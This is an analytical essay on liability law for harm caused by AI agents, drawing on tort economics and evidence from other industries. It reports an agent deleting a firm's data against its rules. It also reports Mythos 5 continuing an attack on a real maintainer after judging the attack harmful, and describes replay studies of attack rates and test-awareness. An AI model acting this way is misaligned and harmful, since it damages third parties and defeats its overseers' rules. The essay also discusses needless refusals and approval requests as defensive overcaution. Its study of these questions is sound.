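Railway and Cursor's maker seem the most responsible, because each could have added an obvious safeguard at the point where the deletion became irreversible. The case against Anthropic is the hardest to prove. After the deletion, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which many readers took for a confession. A model can produce such a list by comparing its instructions with the log, so the list shows what happened but does little to explain why. A claimant would need to know how often the model breaks rules like these, and whether a different model in the same tool would have broken them less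 often.

Suppose the loss was $100,000 and a jury put 40% of the fault on Railway, 30% on Cursor's maker, 20% on PocketOS and 10% on Anthropic. PocketOS could recover at most $80,000, and in practice probably much less, because suppliers' standard contracts often cap liability at about a year's fees. PocketOS's own customers, the rental businesses, have no contract with Railway, Cursor's maker or Anthropic, so those caps would not ordinarily bind them. But any claim they brought against those companies would face the rule against recovering purely financial loss. Their easiest claim is against PocketOS for breach of contract, even though the failure began with another company's software.

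### What does replaying an incident add?

Investigators can measure a model's tendencies by taking the record of an incident up to a critical moment, changing one fact, letting the model continue in a simulated environment, and repeating this many times. How often the model repeats the behavior is evidence about its design, not only about one act.

AISI did this with the attack on the open-source project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model carry on, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

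Telling Mythos 5 that the target was real did not lower its attack rate. After about four edits, it more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules, but it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. When a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was also added, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

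These results help divide responsibility between the developer and the tester. If Mythos 5 had stopped on learning that the maintainer was real, the main fault would have been in what AISI told it. It did not stop, so much of the fault lies in the model, which suggests that Anthropic is responsible for that part. But an explicit prohibition did stop it in most runs, and AISI had not told the agents to keep away from real people. AISI says such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with safety training. That was a reasonable assumption at the time, but a tester who made it now would have much less excuse.

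In Anthropic's replays, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the investigators added clues that it had no authorisation, so clearer instructions might well have prevented that incident. For Mythos 5, stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. The internal research model stopped in the real incident but kept attacking in most of the replays. A court that judged only the act would give it credit for stopping, although the replays suggest that its victims were lucky that it did.

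Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four, including three newer Claude models, did so in 1% or less. These results would look to a claimant's lawyer like proof that a safer design was possible.

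The comparison between models is weaker evidence for a design claim than it looks. Such a claim depends on what was feasible when the developer released the model, and the newer Claude models came later. Opus 4.8 mostly held back because of practical obstacles, so it may have been less able to attack rather than less willing. The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its rate is also hard to interpret.

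Rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's replication of its own incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 delivered an attack in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Both sets of figures may be accurate, because they measure different conduct in different situations. In a lawsuit, each side would choose the scenario that suited it, and the judge would have to decide which was closer to what had happened. A claimant's best evidence would be a replay that changed only the disputed safeguard.

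The claimant would also need access to the model. AISI could replay its incident because it had access to Mythos 5 with the safety filters off and to the model's full written reasoning, and it agreed terms with Anthropic for sharing the unredacted records. Hugging Face has no comparable access. OpenAI has locked away the weights of the prototype that led the attack, so Hugging Face would need OpenAI's consent or a court order before its experts could run the test again.

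## What would each model lead a developer to do?

A lawsuit by Hugging Face would concern a break-in that has already happened, but liability rules also affect what developers do beforehand. A developer that expects to pay for break-ins has a reason to prevent them, though it may also find cheaper ways to avoid paying.

Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School sets out the standard economic model of these incentives in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002). In the model, the best amount of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected cost of the accidents that still happen:

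x + p(x) × h

Here x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident causes. Learned Hand's formula for negligence weighs the same quantities. Shavell also works out what a company that cares only about its own costs would do under each liability rule.

### One accident under two rules

Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that could cause a $2 billion accident, such as a shutdown of hospital computers. The developer can spend nothing, $5 million or $12 million on safety.

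| Safety spending | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $20 million | $20 million |
| $5 million | 0.4% | $8 million | $13 million |
| $12 million | 0.2% | $4 million | $16 million |

Spending $5 million is best. It prevents $12 million of expected harm, whereas the next $7 million would prevent only $4 million more.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm, so its expected costs are those in the last column and it spends $5 million. Under negligence, it pays only if it spent less than due care, the amount the court considers reasonable. If the court sets due care at $5 million, a developer that spends this much owes nothing after an accident, so it again spends $5 million. The developer takes the same precautions under both rules, but the remaining $8 million of expected harm falls on the victims under negligence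 and on the developer under strict liability.

A court also needs to know more under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, it needs to know who caused the harm and how large it was. Under negligence, it also needs to know how careful the developer was and should have been.

### When the developer cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Suppose the developer can pay only $800 million and has no insurance. Its own expected costs are then as follows.

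| Safety spending | Strict liability | Negligence, with due care at $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $8 million | $8 million |
| $5 million | $8.2 million | $5 million |
| $12 million | $13.6 million | $12 million |

Under strict liability the developer now spends nothing, because the $5 million would save it only $4.8 million in expected damages. Under negligence it still takes care, because the same $5 million frees it from all liability. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, proved the general result. With these figures, the developer takes care under strict liability only if it can pay more than about $833 million, and under negligence only if it can pay more than $500 million.

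The example assumes that the developer knows the probabilities and treats a 1% chance of losing $800 million as a cost of $8 million. It also assumes that safety spending does not reduce what the developer can pay victims, that victims cannot protect themselves, and that every accident for which the developer is liable leads to a successful claim. If only one in three did, even a rich developer under strict liability would spend nothing on safety, because its expected costs would be $6.7 million without that spending and $7.7 million with it. Negligence is harder to prove, so fewer claims would succeed, and this could cancel the negligence rule's advantage.

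The most important assumption is that courts can identify due care. If the court mistakenly demanded $12 million of care, a rich developer would spend it, since the alternative is to spend $5 million and face another $8 million in expected damages. The developer with $800 million would spend nothing. If the court demanded too little, both developers would take too little care. There is no agreed standard of care for frontier AI agents, so courts are likely to make mistakes in both directions.

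Whether real developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much, but smaller start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors just after a disaster.

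Those figures are out of date. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). The company still loses a lot of money, but a $2 billion judgment would probably not bankrupt it. An accident that killed a million people would bankrupt any developer.

### Whether to release at all

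So far the developer has chosen only how careful to be. It also chooses how much of the risky activity to do. Just as a driver decides how many miles to drive, a developer decides how many models to release and how soon.

Suppose releasing the agent would earn $10 million before safety costs and damages. Under strict liability, the developer expects to lose $3 million even with the best precautions, so it doesn't release the agent. Under negligence, it spends $5 million on precautions, keeps the other $5 million and releases the agent, even though the release costs society more than it earns.

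A court could in theory call the release itself negligent, but it would have to judge whether the release's value justified its risks. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the analogy of a driver who runs someone over in a large SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough.

Courts also cannot observe every kind of care. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. A developer's equivalent might be how hard its researchers looked for dangerous behaviour that no standard test covers. Under strict liability, the developer benefits from this effort whenever it prevents an accident, and nobody has to prove that the researchers made it. Under negligence, the developer gains little from care that a court will never see. Both differences matter most for activities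 that stay dangerous even when people are careful, which is why blasting has traditionally been subject to strict liability.

Under strict liability, victims who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves, for example by keeping backups. Courts can address this by denying or reducing damages to careless victims. But Shavell shows that no liability rule can generally make both sides choose the right amount of activity, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss.

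Strict liability can also stop worthwhile releases. If the release in the example were worth another $20 million to people who paid nothing for it, it would benefit society, but the developer would still hold it back. Weil expects customers to pay higher prices for AI that is worth the risk. That is plausible for a coding agent, but less so for medical research that anyone can copy.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have health insurance or similar cover. If developers must insure the same losses again, their customers pay for the second policy through higher prices, and this extra cost could outweigh the gain in safety. The objection is weaker where victims have no cover of their own, which may be increasingly true of businesses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*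 (2026) cites a report that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

### Paperwork, records and hindsight

In the model, a developer can reduce its expected damages only by being more careful or less active, but real developers can also reduce them by changing what a court will see.

Negligence, safety-framework laws and credit for compliance programmes all reward care that an outsider can check. A developer therefore has a reason to prefer a precaution that leaves a good record over one that works better but is hard to demonstrate. Weil thinks a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability for a huge scam carried out with its model, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. That may be too pessimistic, because a court can find a whole industry's practice inadequate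 under *The T.J. Hooper*, but the claimant would still have to identify a precaution that would have worked. Under strict liability, paperwork does not reduce damages, so a developer has no legal reason to produce it for show.

A more worrying response is to avoid finding out about risks or writing them down. *Operational Agency* treats logs and risk assessments as evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care, and a developer that ignores warning signs in its files is in an especially weak position. The company's lawyers may therefore discourage engineers from recording a concern that nobody plans to address. This incentive is strongest where liability depends on what people actually knew, as it does for most serious crimes. It is weaker in negligence, where a developer is also liable for risks it should have known about. Courts can weaken it further by holding gaps in the record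 against whoever caused them. *Acting with AI* says that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logging.

Strict liability makes it safer for a developer to investigate its systems' flaws. A memo showing that the developer knew about a flaw doesn't increase ordinary damages, and finding the flaw early may prevent the accident. But the victim still has to prove which agent did the damage, so a developer may study risks thoroughly while keeping poor logs of what its agents do. Requiring logs would fix this.

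Hindsight bias affects any rule that depends on what someone should have foreseen. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 by asking people whether a city should pay for a precaution against floods. Only 24% of those who decided in advance said yes. Among those who learned that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent not to pay. A developer that expects jurors to reason this way may take precautions that cost more than they save. The bias is a problem for negligence, for the risk-utility test and especially for criminal trials. It matters much less under strict liability, where the court does not have to decide whether the precautions were good enough, or when a regulator reviews a model before anything has gone wrong.

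### Moving the liability to someone else

Developers can also use contracts to make another company bear the cost. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that software makers routinely disclaim all liability in their terms, and that courts stopped accepting such disclaimers for physical products decades ago. Disclaimers do not bind third parties, but a developer can require the operator to reimburse it for whatever it has to pay them. Any liability rule gives developers a reason to do this, but strict liability gives them a stronger one because they can no longer escape liability by being careful.

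Shifting the cost to an operator who can prevent the accident and afford the damages is harmless, or even useful. It does harm when the company that could have fixed the problem no longer has a reason to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues more generally that any party that would bear none of a loss will invest too little in preventing it.

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers fully responsible for errors made by the AI systems they use. Developers would be protected from liability for those errors in return for publishing detailed documentation. Although a doctor can check a suspicious answer, only the developer can retrain a model that keeps producing it.

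BSA, the software industry's lobby group, prefers duties of care that match each company's role. Its paper *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation* argues that if a bakery undercooks its pies and customers fall ill, nobody should blame the egg supplier. The comparison is fair to a developer whose customer used a model for something unsuitable, but it doesn't fit an agent that breaks into strangers' systems during ordinary work, because the model was already defective when the developer supplied it.

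Dividing the damages leaves every party with some incentive to prevent harm. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a new Colorado law divides liability between developers and deployers by relative fault in certain discrimination cases. But when the victim is also the user, US law on shared fault gives the developer a strong reason to blame the victim. Americans for Responsible Innovation counts 33 states in which claimants recover nothing once their share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%. Juries may partly correct for this. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites Best and Donohue's finding that juries were less likely to assign victims more than half the fault in states with a 51% bar than in states with no bar.

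A developer can shift fault to users by having the AI ask for their approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the person who approves the last step can be liable while the designer of the faulty component behind it is not. Act-level rules that depend on human fault therefore encourage developers to add approval requests. The mixed model would too, if a hasty "yes" moved the loss from the developer to the user. An agent that asked for approval 50 times an hour would then protect its developer from the loss, even though nobody could read that many requests carefully.

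*Acting with AI* sensibly proposes that the human's share of the fault depend on whether the conditions allowed meaningful judgment. A court could look at what the screen showed, how long the person had to decide, and how many earlier requests had been trivial. A developer strictly liable for all harm to third parties would gain little from a useless approval step.

### Damages for near misses

None of these rules works well for harms so large that no one could pay the damages. Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial that cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into joining. Some become ill and sue. They would receive ordinary damages for their injuries, plus punitive damages because a system that would do this might have done something far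 worse.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's punitive award:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is this victim's loss, and CT is the total compensable loss the developer should expect to cause. EP measures how much precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure over all compensable injuries.

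Suppose that releasing the system created a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, and that each death is valued at $10 million. N is then $100 million. If CT is $5 million, a victim who lost $100,000 has suffered 2% of CT and receives 2% of N, or $2 million, in punitive damages. If precautions against that injury would do only half as much as average to prevent the catastrophe, the punitive damages fall to $1 million.

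The $2 million award is 20 times the victim's loss. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Weil acknowledged on AXRP that current law also requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Legislators could remove that requirement but not the constitutional limit.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that courts would produce erratic estimates, and that developers might find it safer to spend money on good lawyers than on safety research. Weil replies to this kind of worry that individual juries can be wrong as long as they are not biased in one direction. But hindsight bias does push estimates in one direction, and the formula requires jurors to resist it by estimating the risk as it appeared at release, ignoring the accident that brought them to court. People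 find that very hard.

The proposal also depends on how many near misses there are. By Weil's calculation, if 1,000 near misses happen for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. Weil puts that loss at about $10 billion, so the damages could cover harms of up to $10 trillion, the cost of a million deaths. With ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit is $100 billion. A system that behaves well until it can succeed at something much more harmful might produce no near misses.

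Even after a near miss, there may be nobody to sue. In the UK institute's test, the maintainer refused the agent's malicious code and no harm followed. The attempt was a useful warning, but CP was close to zero, so the award under the formula would have been almost nothing.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and responds that the formula must give heavy weight to EP. Estimating EP would require evidence about what causes AI catastrophes, and nobody has yet observed one.

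### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof developer has little reason to buy full insurance, because part of the premium would pay for losses it would never bear. In the $2 billion example, full insurance would cost the developer at least $8 million in premiums, plus $5 million for safety. Going uninsured and taking no care would cost it only $8 million in total.

Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. If the law required full cover, an insurer that could observe the developer's precautions would charge $20 million without them and $8 million with them, so the developer would spend the $5 million on precautions. If the premium were the same either way, the developer would not spend the money. Compulsory cover would also keep out some small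 companies whose work was worth the risk.

Trout's 2025 article argues that insurers could regulate frontier developers fairly well if the law created a specialist insurer for catastrophic risks only, ideally owned by the developers it covers. Each developer would have a stake in its rivals' safety, and none could meet the insurance requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Such an insurer would fill a gap, because existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the article.

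The weak point of insurance is that insurers would struggle to measure and price the model's own tendencies, though they could check security and monitoring. Even METR's reviewers, who had unusual access to Anthropic, could not rule out a higher risk of misalignment. Insurance also does little without liability, according to comments that the Institute for Law & AI published in 2025 on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*. A developer that doesn't have to compensate victims has no need to insure against those payments.

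For losses too large for the private market to insure, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests copying the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs the rest. Weil objects that capping the industry's liability makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) similarly warns that state-backed schemes can let companies keep the profits while the public bears the losses.

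Trout's 2024 paper proposes keeping the incentive by charging developers in advance. Before a large training run, each would pay the government a fee based on the risk of disaster. For the risk in the clinical-trial example, the fee would be $100 million, due even without an accident or a lawsuit. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, using a scoring method that rewards honest answers. But honest experts disagree enormously. If their estimates ranged from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, the fee could be anything from $1 million to $10 billion.

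### Safe harbours and rules before release

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it takes specified steps. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let private organisations licensed by the state certify AI developers. A certified developer would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage.

Like negligence, a safe harbour can give developers a reason to take precautions even if they could not pay full damages, and they know in advance what to do. But the certified steps may be the wrong ones. Suppose certification in the $2 billion example costs $5 million but reduces the chance of an accident only from 1% to 0.9%. Without the safe harbour, a rich developer under strict liability would spend $5 million on precautions that reduce the chance to 0.4%, and expect to pay $8 million in damages. Certification costs the same and removes the damages, so the developer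 switches, and expected harm rises from $8 million to $18 million.

Americans for Responsible Innovation identifies several ways this could happen. Certifiers, like auditors whom developers choose and pay, might compete by being lenient. Safety methods could become obsolete within months, and the state might lack the expertise to notice. The most reckless developers could stay out of a voluntary scheme. A law could avoid the worst of this by treating certification as evidence of care that a victim could rebut, rather than as immunity.

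Rules that apply before release are the most direct remedy for catastrophic risk, provided the penalty is large enough, because they do not depend on a victim, a near miss or the developer's ability to pay. The maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million. If a law with that maximum required the $5 million of precautions, a developer that cared only about money would skip them even if it was certain to be caught. If a regulator could block the release, the developer would risk losing the whole $10 million of earnings.

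The regulator also has to know which precautions work. A negligence court faces the same problem when it sets due care, but the regulator has to solve it earlier and with less evidence. Weil prefers liability because it leaves the question to the companies, which know most about their own systems. But Weil would consider requiring approval before release, as the United States does for new medicines, if near misses turned out to be rare. Weil also accepts that liability gives a developer too little reason to fund safety research that its rivals can use for free, and that it cannot easily deal with the pressure to release before competitors.

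Legislators can combine the two, but they need to say explicitly that following the rules does not remove liability. Courts sometimes read a regulatory scheme as replacing ordinary tort claims. If a court did so, a rule that legislators meant as a minimum would become a safe harbour, and a developer that met it would have little legal reason to do more.

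## What do other industries show about liability and safety?

Shavell's model predicts how a company that cares only about its own costs would respond to liability. Real companies and their customers may respond differently, but the effect of liability is hard to measure because accident rates also change with technology, regulation and publicity. The most convincing studies compare products or people affected by a legal change with similar ones that were not.

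### Liability and new medical devices

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Its implants began to break up inside patients, and it filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of raw polymer for each implant. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial. Defending itself took DuPont ten years and cost more than $40 million, though it had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from the polymer.

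DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, including heart valves and pacemakers. Other large suppliers did the same. In a survey from the time, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

A simple model explains why the suppliers left instead of charging more. Suppose that what implant makers will pay for a unit of material ranges evenly from 0 to 1, so that at price p a share 1 − p of them buy. If each unit sold exposes the supplier to an expected liability cost of l, and the material costs nothing to make, its profit is

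(p − l) × (1 − p)

which is highest at p = (1 + l) ÷ 2. Without liability, the price is 0.50 and half the implant makers buy. If l is 0.6, the price rises to 0.80 and only a fifth buy. Once l reaches 1, nobody will pay enough to cover the risk, so the supplier leaves the market. Its other customers are unaffected, and so is its reason to develop new materials for them.

To test this, Galasso and Luo used 46,645 US medical-device patents with application dates from 1985 to 1995. They compared narrow technical categories made up mostly of implants with all the others, leaving out jaw and breast implants because their failures might have scared off patients directly. Before 1990, the implant categories averaged 0.52 fewer patents a year than the others. After 1990, the others averaged 2.06, so the implant categories would have averaged about 1.54 had the gap stayed the same. They averaged 0.56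 fewer than that, or 36% fewer.

The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers left. American companies' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. This suggests that the shortage of materials was the main cause, since fear of implants among patients would have hurt both American and foreign companies. The suppliers' patenting of polymers did not fall significantly.

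This is good evidence that liability can reduce innovation, and that the loss can fall on companies other than the one being sued, but it doesn't show that liability usually has this effect. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier large studies that suggest liability can increase innovation. Viscusi and Moore found that American companies with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s also spent more on research. Galasso and Luo's own 2017 study found that medical-device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability. One explanation is that liability creates demand for safer products. Galasso and Luo also estimate that the lost implants cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't subtract the cost of the injuries that some of those implants would have caused.

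Galasso and Luo's later paper on lawsuits against device makers, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, comes closer to testing whether liability makes manufacturers more careful. It finds that lawsuits appear to lead companies to develop safer devices, which gives that prediction some support. Lawsuits also reduce launches of new devices in the category concerned, but not in other categories, and do not slow the companies' patenting.

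Galasso and Luo write that suppliers in AI might withdraw as DuPont did, because harms are hard to predict and many companies that build on a general-purpose input are small enough to go bankrupt. A frontier developer sells access to its model to thousands of such companies. If one of them goes bankrupt after a large accident, the victims will look for a richer defendant. In *Garcia*, the family sued Google as well as the company behind Character.AI, and the judge let claims proceed on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the app.

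This complicates the argument that making frontier developers pay would protect small application builders. A developer might refuse to serve a medical start-up whose fees are tiny compared with the damages it could cause. But DuPont supplied an ordinary industrial polymer and had no part in designing the jaw joint, so it could avoid the risk only by leaving the market, whereas a developer can also make its model safer. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers that took no part in designing or making implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. A similar exemption would suit a company that only rents out computers much better than one that trained the model.

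### Aircraft owners who lost the right to sue

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' product liability for small aircraft once the planes were 18 years old. That let researchers study owners and pilots separately from manufacturers. A manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so if accidents fall once it is no longer liable, the people who fly the plane must have changed their behavior.

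Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008) uses records of more than 210,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. It analyses a sample of 20,000, half of which had been in an accident, and weights the results to match the whole fleet. It controls for each plane's model, age and year of manufacture, and for changes over time that affected all planes.

Once owners could no longer sue the manufacturer, the chance that a plane had an accident in a given year fell by about 11%, from 0.74% to 0.66%. Helland and Tabarrok got almost the same figure when they looked only at planes that turned 18 after the law had passed. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, and found no such fall. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes showed a fall of about 15%, but this could easily have been due to chance. In the version they published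 in 2012, the fall was 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Finding it among pilots is striking because they already risk their lives. Part of the explanation is that they flew less or at safer times. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying fell by about two thirds, from a low starting point. The evidence on total hours flown was weak, partly because the data covered only two years after the law passed.

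The result supports the prediction that users take less care when makers are liable. It cannot show whether liability made aircraft safer overall, because the threat of lawsuits may have led manufacturers to design safer planes.

Liability can also affect safety through prices. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that small-plane manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. In their account, the increase reduced sales of new planes by 90%, so the fleet grew older, and its age raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to choose homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Recessions and high fuel prices hurt sales then too, so liability seems unlikely to have caused the whole fall.

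The nearest AI equivalent of the homebuilt plane is an open-weight model that a business runs itself. If liability made hosted models much more expensive, some customers would switch to models whose safeguards they could remove and whose developers would be hard to sue. Old models are less of a problem than old planes, because a developer can withdraw or update a hosted model at any time. Ending a developer's liability for its older hosted models would be a mistake, since the developer could still make them safer.

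The aircraft study is more relevant to operators. A pilot who cannot sue still has a strong reason to avoid a crash, whereas an operator whose agent deletes a stranger's records may lose nothing. The AI LEAD Act would protect most operators as long as the developer can pay, and their response to that protection could well be larger than 11%. Making third parties bear the loss would improve their behaviour only if they could reduce the risk, and the second company in the storage example did not know that the agent existed.

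### Doctors whose patients could not sue

In malpractice cases, courts judge individual decisions, such as whether a doctor should have ordered a scan. Critics have long argued that this leads to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The effect is hard to measure because nearly all patients can sue, which leaves few who can't to compare them with.

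Active-duty personnel in the US military could not sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they could sue if treated at a civilian hospital. Their families could sue in either place. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes how the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used these differences to compare active-duty inpatients on and off base, with records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. They used the families to account for other differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to hospitals they could sue.

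Both methods gave about the same answer. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care, measured by spending, and 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients were more likely to die or to return to hospital. They call the 5% figure only "suggestive evidence" in the published version, *Defensive Medicine* (2019).

Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried, so they may have less to gain from ordering tests, and active-duty patients are unusually healthy. Counting deaths and readmissions would also miss some harms, such as lasting disability. Still, this is the best evidence here for the prediction of defensive practice. It also weakens the prediction that liability for individual decisions makes people more careful in ways that matter, at least for professionals who already have training, supervisors and a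 conscience.

An AI developer's equivalent of the unnecessary scan is an extra warning, a refusal of a harmless request, or one more demand for approval. As with scans, most of the burden falls on someone else, in this case the user. Some of these precautions are worthwhile, such as the confirmation step in the storage example, which prevented enough harm to justify the burden. A developer practises defensively when it adds a check that would look good after an accident but doesn't prevent enough harm to justify the burden. In the medical figures, testing changed a lot but total spending changed only a little, which gives a rough sense of proportion.

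### Compliance programmes on paper

The evidence on compliance programmes is much weaker, because companies choose whether to have one. A company with a good programme may have fewer violations because of the programme, or because its careful managers both run a good programme and prevent violations in other ways.

*Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (Parker and Nielsen, 2006) reports a survey of 2,321 of Australia's largest businesses about compliance with competition and consumer law, to which 999 replied. The questionnaire asked whether each business had each of 21 specific elements of a good compliance programme. Of the businesses that replied, 46% had a quarter of the elements or fewer, and only 6% had more than three quarters.

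| Element | Businesses that said they had it |
|---|---|
| A clear system for handling customers' complaints | 91% |
| A written compliance policy | 45% |
| Written policies to encourage and protect whistleblowers | 43% |
| Regular compliance reports from managers | 26% |
| Systematic outside audits for breaches | 17% |
| An employee disciplined for breaking the policy in the past five years | 12% |

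Businesses tended to adopt measures that were cheap or that they needed anyway to keep their customers. Parker and Nielsen call the programmes "partial, symbolic and half-hearted". The last row is ambiguous, because a business that never broke the rules would have nobody to discipline. But the businesses were describing themselves, so their programmes were probably no better than they reported.

One example is a price-fixing cartel among fire-protection companies in Queensland. A company in the cartel held compliance training for its Brisbane managers in late 1995. One manager skipped the training and kept attending the cartel's meetings until May 1997. The managers who attended the training didn't tell the company's lawyer what they had been doing.

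More encouragingly, the survey found that businesses the regulator had investigated had more of the demanding elements of a compliance programme, such as training, audits and discipline, even after allowing for their size and industry. Businesses with fuller programmes also reported better day-to-day management of compliance. The survey was done only once, so it cannot prove that investigations or programmes caused these differences. In 2003–04 the regulator received 48,724 complaints and inquiries, investigated 634 and took 20 to court, so most businesses had little reason to expect an investigation.

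Research finds that companies with some types of compliance programme have fewer recorded violations, but the effect is modest. Recorded violations are also a poor measure of whether a programme works. Benjamin van Rooij and Melissa Rorie point out in *How Can We Tell Whether Compliance Programs Work?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) that businesses tidy up before inspections and are unlikely to report their most serious offences, and that many victims of corporate crime never learn they are victims. An effective programme may even increase the count by finding violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Soltes (2018) notes in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* that managers, too, struggle to tell what their own spending on compliance achieves.

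This evidence supports the prediction of compliance on paper, which matters for laws such as California's SB 53. A published safety framework resembles the written policy in the table, which is one of the easier things to produce. A delayed release, or a manager who lost a bonus for ignoring a warning, would be a better sign that a developer takes its framework seriously. Parker and Nielsen add that courts and regulators can usually recognise a superficial programme after a breach, when they can question witnesses and demand documents, but are much easier to fool when they set general criteria in advance or rely on other people's reviews. Most proposals for auditing frontier developers would work in these latter ways.

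### What carries over to frontier AI

In Helland and Tabarrok's data, small aircraft had 1,778 accidents in 1993. An 11% fall would be about 200 accidents, while chance alone would typically move the total by about 40. If AI agents seriously damaged ten outside companies in a year, an 11% fall would be about one company, and nobody could distinguish that from chance. Insurers have the same problem when they set premiums, because they rely on records of many similar losses.

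Researchers would also struggle to find a comparison group. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has a cutoff date, a little like the aircraft law's 18-year cutoff. But developers usually sell the same model in Europe, America and Asia, so a rule in one place may change the product everywhere. A developer might also replace a model several times before a study of its accidents appeared.

Developers have changed their products after being sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued it, and Character.AI, which had also been sued, stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 that November. But regulators, legislators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so it is impossible to say how much of the change was due to liability.

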